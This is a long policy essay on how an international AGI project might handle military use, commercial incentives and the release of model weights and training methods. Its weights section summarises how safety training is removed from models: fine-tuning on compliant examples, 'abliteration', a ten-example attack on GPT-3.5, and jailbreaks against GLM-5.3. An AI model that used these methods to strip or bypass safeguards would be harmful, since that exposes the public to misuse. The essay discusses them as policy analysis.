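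Another proposal would admit only defensive work. The project could then help members protect hospitals and power grids, which voters would surely want. Flanders adopted a similar rule in 2018, when it allowed government money for military research at civilian institutions as long as the research did not support offensive weapons. It had in effect barred such funding since the 1990s, and it has relaxed the rules further since 2018.

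With a general model, the boundary is hard to draw even before anyone relaxes it. According to Anthropic, the supposed danger behind the June order was a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, but anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it before the owner installs the repair, so the government and the company could disagree about whether the same request was defensive. A defensive clause would still exclude some things, such as designing a missile, but it would not settle the cyber cases, where the evidence of military usefulness is strongest.

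The last option is for armed forces to run separate systems. France's atomic energy commission has a separate division for military work, and CERN relies on the same idea when it accepts partners that fence off the military part of their campus. Separation keeps secret work out of the project's offices, so foreign scientists can stay and the council can publish its decisions. But if the project released its weights or methods, the armed forces could still build their own systems from them.

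Separation would be more convincing if the project withheld both. Armed forces already have other suppliers, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber ability by only four to seven months. A project at or behind the frontier could therefore refuse military work without depriving its members of much. But if the project were well ahead of everyone else, its members' armed forces would want its model because no other supplier could match it, and the member governments would have the votes to give them access.

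### What a civilian clause could still achieve

Altmann and colleagues want to keep civil clauses but acknowledge that these do not prevent all military use. Scheffran concedes that a clause cannot rule out the military relevance of civilian research, but argues that it raises the barriers to military work and strengthens the alternatives. Ellis says CERN's clause has allowed the laboratory to host teams from both India and Pakistan, and from both Iran and the United States. Alexander Glazov, of the German research center DESY, adds that many physicists chose their field because it was not military. Glazov thinks military work there would restrict access, put off foreign investors and make the laboratory a possible target in a war.

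Like other science megaprojects, an AGI project would find it easier to attract staff and foreign partners if it were civilian, because some researchers would refuse to join a military project and some countries would refuse to pay for one. But civilian status would not keep the data center from being a target, because an enemy would treat it as a military asset whatever the treaty said.

Civil clauses are also under pressure in fields with much less at stake. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and bars them from adopting such clauses. DESY's directors opened a discussion about whether to keep theirs, and staff responded with protests and a petition. An AGI project would face this pressure as soon as it had a useful model.

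An AGI project's clause against military work would last longer if it covered conduct that outsiders can check. The project could promise to accept no defense funding, to employ no one on loan from an army or intelligence service, and to build no special versions for military customers. It could publish its accounts and contracts to show that it was keeping these promises, even if its model weights and methods stayed secret.

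## Economic value and the incentive to withhold results

An AGI project that excluded all militaries would still own something worth a great deal of money, which would give its members a reason to withhold results. CERN's members could give their results away partly because nobody could have sold them. Economists have a well-known argument that governments should fund research of this kind because private firms have little incentive to do so.

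### Why governments pay for science and give it away

The argument goes back to papers by Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow starts from the fact that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Anyone who pays for it can copy it at almost no cost and undercut the seller. The owner could instead use it privately, but using it in production reveals part of it, and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs.

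Patents help discoverers only a little in getting paid for their results. Arrow imagines tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. In principle, everyone who chose the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer. So should a second inventor who tested related metals because of the result, and anyone who benefited from that inventor's work. No patent law could keep track of all these uses. Private firms therefore do less research than society needs, especially basic research, because its results serve mainly as material for further research and a firm can profit from them only by preventing others from using them.

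Secrecy also wastes the research that firms do carry out. Once somebody has paid for a discovery, letting others use it costs almost nothing, so from society's point of view it should be free. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls arguing in 1959 that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research because they are much more used to making their findings public.

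CERN fits this argument almost perfectly, but Nelson later admitted a mistake in it that matters for AI. He assumed in his 1959 paper that nobody could patent a discovery about nature, but American courts have upheld patents on things like purified natural substances, and some patent holders have used their rights to keep competing researchers out. Nelson also believed that basic researchers took little interest in practical uses, until he studied the invention of the transistor. Most modern research, even in universities, is in fields that exist to solve practical problems, and Nelson counts computer science among them. In such a field, a fundamental result can also be valuable, which gives its owner a reason to withhold it.

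### Frontier AI as a product

A firm with a frontier model largely escapes Arrow's difficulty, because it can sell the use of the information without handing the information over. Customers send questions to the firm's servers and receive answers without receiving the weights. They can also try the model before they spend much, so they know what they are buying. Competitors can learn something from the answers, but so far this has not stopped the leading firms from charging for them.

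AI companies already bring in very large sums. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. These are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, and the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and the company was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

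Quick sales do not guarantee profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion, more than half of its $16.3 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Even so, investors are not holding back as Arrow expected, and no treaty is needed to make firms invest in frontier AI. By the end of October, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

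You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better models. A firm that gave its best model away would weaken that loop and have less to spend on the next model. A public project that did the same would have to ask taxpayers for the difference.

An open AGI project would need far more money than CERN does. CERN puts its member states' contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $1.5 billion. A single training run still costs less than that. The most expensive one as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to a chart that Dror Poleg keeps from Epoch AI's data. But the final run is only a small part of the total cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of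 2026 alone, enough to cover all CERN members' contributions for about six years. Part of that money went on serving customers, which a research project could do less of, but a one-gigawatt data center still costs about $38 billion before it opens.

Germany, CERN's largest contributor, pays 20.4 percent of the total, or 252 million Swiss francs. The same share of Anthropic's current annualized spending would be about $8 billion. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, so a parliament that approved one year's budget might face a much larger request the next year.

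The final training run costs relatively little because the developer has already paid to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Anyone who learned the results could reproduce the model for a fraction of the original cost, so a firm has nearly as much reason to protect its training methods as its weights.

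### Joining and publishing, an illustrative example

Simple arithmetic shows how these amounts affect a government's choices. The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and leave out war, accidents and misuse. Let P be what a member gains from taking part, for instance by training its engineers, and let c be its share of the cost. Let S be what it gains from the results if the project gives them to everyone, and X what it gains if only members have them.

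Suppose the project will go ahead and publish everything whether or not a particular state joins. A member gets P + S − c, where P is the benefit reserved for members, S is the value of the published results to each state, and c is the cost of joining. A state that stays out still gets S, so it joins only if P is greater than c. The value of the published results therefore gives it no reason to contribute. Once the members have results, they publish willingly if S is at least as large as X, the value of keeping the results to themselves.

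| | CERN | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| P, gain from taking part | 20 | 20 |
| c, share of the cost | 10 | 100 |
| S, gain if everyone has the results | 5 | 500 |
| X, gain if only members have them | 5 | 800 |
| Does the state join (P > c)? | Yes | No |
| Do members publish willingly (S ≥ X)? | Yes | No |

In the CERN column, a state gains 10 by joining, and the members lose nothing by publishing. These payoffs summarize the four conditions that made CERN's openness stable. In the AGI column, a member of an open project gets 20 + 500 − 100 = 420, but a state that stays out gets 500 without contributing. If the members built AGI, each would be 300 better off keeping it among themselves than publishing it.

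Both failures depend on the assumptions. A government might value the experience of building AGI at far more than 20, and if the value were above 100, it would join even an open project. The rule for joining also changes if the project cannot happen without a particular state. The United States might be in that position, and it would then compare 420 with nothing. But it could also consider building AGI alone, or with a few allies, and keeping the results.

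The incentive to publish depends on what would be disclosed. A budget or a council vote has hardly any commercial value, so members can publish it without losing money. The same is true of a warning that a training method makes models deceptive, since a competitor's accident could hurt everyone. Members have more reason to withhold a technique that makes the model more reliable, because customers will pay for reliability. They have the most to gain from withholding weights and complete training methods.

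Withholding AGI can be sensible for each member and still bad for the world. In an example with ten members and forty outsiders, withholding it gives each member 720, or 7,200 in total, and gives the outsiders nothing. Publishing it gives the members 4,200 in total and the outsiders 20,000, so the overall value is more than three times as high. This is the waste of knowledge that Arrow described, on a very large scale, and it is the best economic argument for open AGI if the dangers are ignored.

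The outsiders could in principle pay for publication. The ten members would lose 3,000 in total, so 75 from each of the forty outsiders would cover the loss and leave each outsider 425 better off. But an outsider that paid nothing would receive the same file, so each would wait for the others to pay. Collecting the payments would require an authority that could tax countries, and no such authority exists.

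Publishing each model only after a better one replaces it would cost the members less. This might work well with today's models, because customers who want the best quickly lose interest in last year's version. It would work less well with AGI. An employer who needs a competent accountant does not need a brilliant one, so many customers would use a free copy of the first AGI instead of paying for the second.

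### Intelsat, a shared business

Governments have successfully shared a technology with obvious commercial value, but they did so through a business. Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history and proposes it as an alternative to CERN and the Manhattan Project.

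The United States could have built the network alone. It was well ahead in communications satellites, and AT&T wanted to build an international system. But the government feared that AT&T would serve only rich countries, where most of the telephone traffic was. It also wanted to reach the developing world before communism spread there, and to win a quick victory in the space race. So in 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system together with other countries. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

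Each Intelsat member invested capital and paid for the service it used. In exchange, it received satellite connections, a return on its investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Its companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology, so Intelsat did not have to become a good engineering company.

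Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members would dilute the founders' shares, but under the agreements the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after sixty days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

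Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started two years later and stayed small. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 percent, and COMSAT began to hand over management. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Competition from other satellite systems and fiber-optic cables later weakened it, and its members privatized it in 2001.

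Intelsat shows that a joint project can be quick, useful and commercially serious while one country dominates it. Access to its technical data was a benefit of membership, so it is not a precedent for open publication. Sharing the data among members was also safer than it would be with AGI, because a country that had Intelsat's drawings still needed a satellite and a rocket, and the American government controlled the rockets. A member that received an AGI project's weights could copy them, leave, and start selling the same service.

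### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill used this history to draft a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is unusually specific about who would own what.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing". The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and companies, but companies would get no votes. Like Intelsat, it would hire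 one or more firms to do the development. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the firms would otherwise attempt, and share the profits in proportion to investment.

Members would give up frontier training outside the project. A non-member could still be in good standing if it verifiably stopped such training and did not attack members. It would receive cheap but restricted use of the models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

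Equity changes the example above because results no longer go to everyone. A member now gets 20 + 800 − 100 = 720. If outsiders get nothing, every state that can afford the fee wants to join. The proposal does give outsiders some benefits, so suppose that an outsider in good standing receives benefits worth 300, and that paying for them lowers each member's X from 800 to 700. A member then gets 620, more than twice what the outsider gets, so joining is still worthwhile. If the results were published, the member would get only 420.

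The project restores the reason to join by ending free publication. If it released the weights, anyone with enough hardware could offer the same service, the price would fall toward the cost of running the model, and little profit would be left to share. The draft treaty allows the weights to be released only with two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With 52 percent, the United States could block a release alone, and every other shareholder would be voting on whether to give up its own dividends.

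European advocates who kept CERN's name proposed a similar arrangement. The Centre for Future Generations suggests paying shareholders dividends from commercial models and sharing data sets and research with participating countries and companies. The income could fund further research or reduce the cost to taxpayers. This is probably a more realistic way to finance frontier AI than annual grants, but it has little in common with the publication clause in CERN's convention.

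The benefits for outsiders also have to be worth more than what a country could gain by training its own AGI, so benefit sharing works best on the countries least able to compete. Most countries have no prospect of training one, and almost any offer would be enough for them. A country with a serious program might value its own AGI at 400 and turn down benefits worth 300, and the members would then have to offer more or enforce the trade ban.

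A monopoly might also improve its product more slowly. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. MacAskill lists reduced innovation among the drawbacks of centralizing AGI, but also wants the project to be able to pause when safety requires it. A weaker incentive to hurry would make pausing easier, as long as no rival outside the project was catching up.

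### How far the comparison with satellites goes

Forethought's history of Intelsat lists economic value among the differences between satellites and AGI. Satellite communication was worth around $23 billion a year in 2025, while the AI market was already worth over $600 billion, and AGI could in principle do every kind of paid work. Forethought thinks this might make agreement easier, since even a small share of such a large sum is worth having. A larger prize does make joining more attractive, but it also makes it more tempting to break the agreement later.

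Governments were also more involved in satellites from the start. American agencies had developed much of the early technology, whereas firms lead AGI development and own nearly all the chips. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This gives the allies more influence over the terms, but it may also slow the talks. The satellite negotiations were fast partly because the Europeans realized they could not build a rival system.

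The difference in military importance weakens the analogy most. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left the commercial network to Intelsat, but American export controls still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. Forethought expects AGI to matter far more to armed forces, and suggests limiting membership to close intelligence partners or giving only a few founders full access to the technology. Either option might well satisfy the armed forces, but it would make an already closed project more exclusive.

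MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Its nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's people and would hold 67 percent of the equity. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 1 percent without paying. MacAskill argues that a fairer project may not be feasible, and that the likely alternative is a single country making all the decisions. Nine governments can restrain one another, but the plan does not meet the demand for consent from everyone else, because it gives them dividends without a vote.

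Countries outside the founding group would also have to trust the founders to keep providing the promised benefits. A country that stops its own training gives up its bargaining power at once, while most of the benefits come later, when the project may no longer need its cooperation. Forethought lists how to enforce such promises among its unanswered questions, particularly if one member gains a decisive advantage. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote decides whether a country is in good standing. If every share carried a vote, the founders' 67 percent would be just enough to decide on their own which countries remained eligible for benefits.

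## What follows from publishing model weights

If the members of an AGI project voted to let anyone download the finished model instead of selling their results, they would lose control over who could use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options.

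### What a published file can do

Nobody can recall published model weights, but nobody can recall CERN's collision data or the human genome either, and hardly anyone would want to. The difference is what people can do with the copies. Collision data record what happened in a detector, and a physicist who downloads them still has to analyze them. Researchers who download the human genome get a sequence and still have to work out what the genes do. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which researchers published in 2005, is a closer parallel because someone could use it to recreate the virus. But doing so still takes a well-equipped laboratory and people with rare skills, and an AGI's weights would supply much of that skill.

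Running a model also costs far less than training one. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, an attempt costs about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

Scientists who publish a mistake can publish a correction, and other scientists have good reason to use it. An AI developer can publish a safer version of a model, but people who want the dangerous version will keep their copies.

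### How safeguards survive further training

Developers usually make a model safer by training it further on examples in which it refuses harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, and anyone who has them can change them again. Some users train the model on examples in which it complies. Others find the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it, which is called abliteration. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for further training, so they didn't need the weights.

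Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of "uncensored" models are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. The same researchers warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose.

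Attackers often do not need to retrain a model to misuse it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that required building a working attack on a known flaw (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's findings on the earlier model also suggest that its safeguards were limited.

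A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers from scratch. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

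The filtering results are the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but they have limits that matter for AGI. The models tested were tiny by frontier standards, and a government could train one on far more than 300 million tokens. The models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. An AGI would be better at looking things up and at working out what it had never read. Filtering is hard even to attempt for cyberattacks, because a model learns to find flaws from the same code it uses to learn programming.

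### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If the best open-weight models were as good as the best closed ones, a public project that published its weights would add little danger. Several organizations measure the gap as the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and averages the gap over several months. CAISI estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, and includes some tests it has never published. AISI measures only cyber ability. It gives models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, and runs the simulated network attack ten times. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a gap for GLM-5.2 from an index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months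 behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a cyber estimate for GLM-5.3, based on a version of Epoch AI's index.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 |
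| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored nearly the same on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, at 91.4 and 92.9 percent. On an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models also have useful qualities that benchmarks miss, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

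The trend is also unclear. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability, because the frontier moves fast. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 40 percent as long. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI was about to release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached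 step 28.5. In a test of building attacks on browser software, those models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

These measurements suggest that when a developer withholds frontier weights, someone else currently publishes a model of similar ability roughly half a year later. The figure depends on other developers continuing to publish, and they may not. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026, and their models would then fall further behind.

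### The marginal-risk test

A demonstration that an open-weight model can help an attacker proves little by itself, because the attacker might get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or another model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. The analyst first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without the model and how well existing defenses cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

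The test can count for or against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the open models of that time posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made them easy to produce and the victims had few effective defenses.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, compared the result with existing open and closed models, and published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous. This was a sensible way to test a model that other people would modify, but the comparison with closed models is less convincing because their developers can still detect and ban an attacker.

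Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured against a baseline that moves with each new release. If each developer may add a little risk to what is already public, the total can grow without any release failing the test. For example, if ten successive releases each made attackers 5 percent more effective than the last, attackers would end up 63 percent more effective. A project could avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed starting point as well as with the newest rival, and by checking whether defenses had improved in the meantime.

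A frontier AGI would do badly on either comparison. By definition, no one could yet download an equally capable model, so releasing its weights would raise the capability available to the public from that of the best open-weight model to that of the AGI.

### What open weights offer

Publishing model weights has benefits, some of which are impossible without access to the weights. AISI's researchers need weights for some of their safety work, which studies what happens inside a model. CAISI, an American agency, downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without having to ask the developer. If an AGI project published its weights, suspicious governments could check its model in the same way.

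Users gain privacy and stability too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to a supplier, and the supplier cannot alter or discontinue the hospital's copy. Competition also lowers prices. According to AISI, cyber tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both reliably solved cost an average of $15.17 each with Claude and $6.12 with GLM at the developers' advertised prices.

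Open weights can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, acknowledge that its abilities can also help people secure their own systems. Even a small organization that no firm has approved for early access can download the model.

The benefits of publishing a model, like the risks, depend on what it adds to the models already available. Another model at the level of GLM-5.3 would do little to break up a monopoly, because GLM-5.3 is already available. A published frontier AGI would do a great deal to break one up, and would also greatly help attackers, because nothing comparable would already be public. Losing that benefit is the most difficult part of the case against releasing it.

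### Delayed release, an illustrative example

One compromise is to give defenders the model before publishing it. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month. They fix 100 in the first month and 90 in the second, and after *n* months 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ remain. The table below also includes slower repairs and a threat that nobody can fix.

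| Months before release | Left if defenders fix 10% a month | Left if they fix 3% a month | Left if no fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 531 | 833 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 282 | 694 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 80 | 481 | 1,000 |

A two-year delay would remove most of the danger at 10 percent, but at 3 percent defenders would need almost seven years to get down to 80 flaws.

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that the program helped the defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model, and that GLM-5.3 ended this head start. About four months passed between the two releases. In the example, 656 flaws would remain after four months at the faster rate and 885 at the slower one.

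Glasswing's public record suggests that the slower rate is closer to the truth, at least for open-source software. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported, or plans to report, to software maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, in which the ledger for early November listed 4,866 flaws as reported and 217 as fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its overall count in the previous two months and marked only 15 more as fixed.

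The number 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws as patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every fix that maintainers have published, even when they never answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2 they had patched 532 more, or roughly 100 a month, while the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. They therefore fixed slightly more than 3 percent of the average backlog each month.

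This estimate may be unfair to defenders in some ways. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and some described flaws that do not exist. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Large companies also seem to work faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been exploited.

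In other respects the estimate is too favorable. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck, so a model that is better at finding flaws would mainly add to the review backlog. A patch also helps only the users who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce such exploits before the repaired software reached users.

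If an AGI could confirm flaws, write reliable patches and test them, defenders might fix far more than 10 percent a month. A delay would then be much more useful, provided maintainers trusted the patches and users installed them quickly. But the next model would find flaws that this one had missed, so the project would need a new delay for each release.

### Threats without a patch

Delay helps against software flaws because defenders can use the same model to find and fix them. A model that helped someone design a pathogen would give defenders no such remedy. They can't fix people's vulnerability to disease with a software update, and a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. If waiting fixes nothing, all 1,000 dangers in the example remain after two years.

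A delay would still postpone the harm, and governments could use the time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which many biological projects need. But screening needs cooperation from suppliers in many countries, and one careless supplier could be enough for an attacker. Delaying a release does not by itself advance these preparations, so a project that delayed publication for biological reasons would need to tie the release to working defenses instead of a date.

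Filtering is therefore more useful against biological threats, because specialized biological knowledge is easier to leave out of a model, while delay is more useful against cyberattacks, because it allows time to repair software flaws. An AGI might well pose both threats, in which case the project could publish the weights only after addressing both.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with tiers. Developers could publish modest models freely, while more capable ones would face stricter conditions. In the shorter essay, the three researchers add that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Government institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds and testing methods. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured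 argument stating exactly what is safe and giving the evidence.

The proposal improves on a simple delay because it bases the decision on what a model can do and how well society can cope with it. It also fills a gap in LAION's petition, which gave no rule for deciding which models belonged in a closed laboratory. But the rule is still only an outline, because its thresholds depend on standards that do not yet exist.

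Tiers are also weak when developers adopt them separately. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological and other weapons. By July, DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, was outperforming Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had to establish that before its release.

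Tiers would work better in an international AGI project than across the industry as a whole, because a single council could make them binding on everything the project produced, though not on anyone else. The tier for verified users also has a weakness, since a theft or leak from any one of them would make the model public, and the project could not recall that copy any more than it could recall a model it had published itself.

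A safety case for publishing a model's weights would have to cover what other people might turn the model into. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards before they measure the danger, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Even a good test covers only the methods known at the time, and a published AGI would still be available when people develop better ones.

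### When release is tolerable

Publishing weights is easiest to defend when the model adds little to what attackers can already download. It is also defensible when the dangerous abilities depend on knowledge that the developer left out and others would struggle to restore, or when defenders have had time to fix most of the weaknesses the model could exploit. Many narrow scientific models meet at least one of these conditions, and so do general models some way behind the frontier.

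A frontier AGI would probably meet none of these conditions. It would be far ahead of any open-weight model, and it could work out much of what its developers had filtered from the data. It would also find software flaws faster than people now fix them, and some of the threats it created could not be fixed.

The strongest argument for publishing the weights is that a project with the only AGI might use it to dominate everyone else. Withholding them could then also do permanent damage, if the project became powerful enough to ignore later demands for release. But a council that withholds the weights for six months can normally still publish them afterwards, whereas publication cannot be reversed. This favors waiting as long as the project's members can still restrain one another.

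A cautious project could promise to publish each model's weights only after others had released open-weight models of similar ability, so that it would never be the first to release a model with a new dangerous ability. This would do little to break up a monopoly, but researchers could still study the model's internals, and a hospital could still run it on its own machines.

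## What follows from publishing training methods

A project could keep its model weights secret and still publish its training methods. This would be much closer to what CERN does, because readers would need an expensive machine to repeat the work. But accelerators have stayed expensive, while the compute needed to match a given AI model falls severalfold every year.

### What a reader still needs

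Only readers who already have compute, data and skilled staff can use published methods immediately. Compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, greater training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field were equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase in compute.

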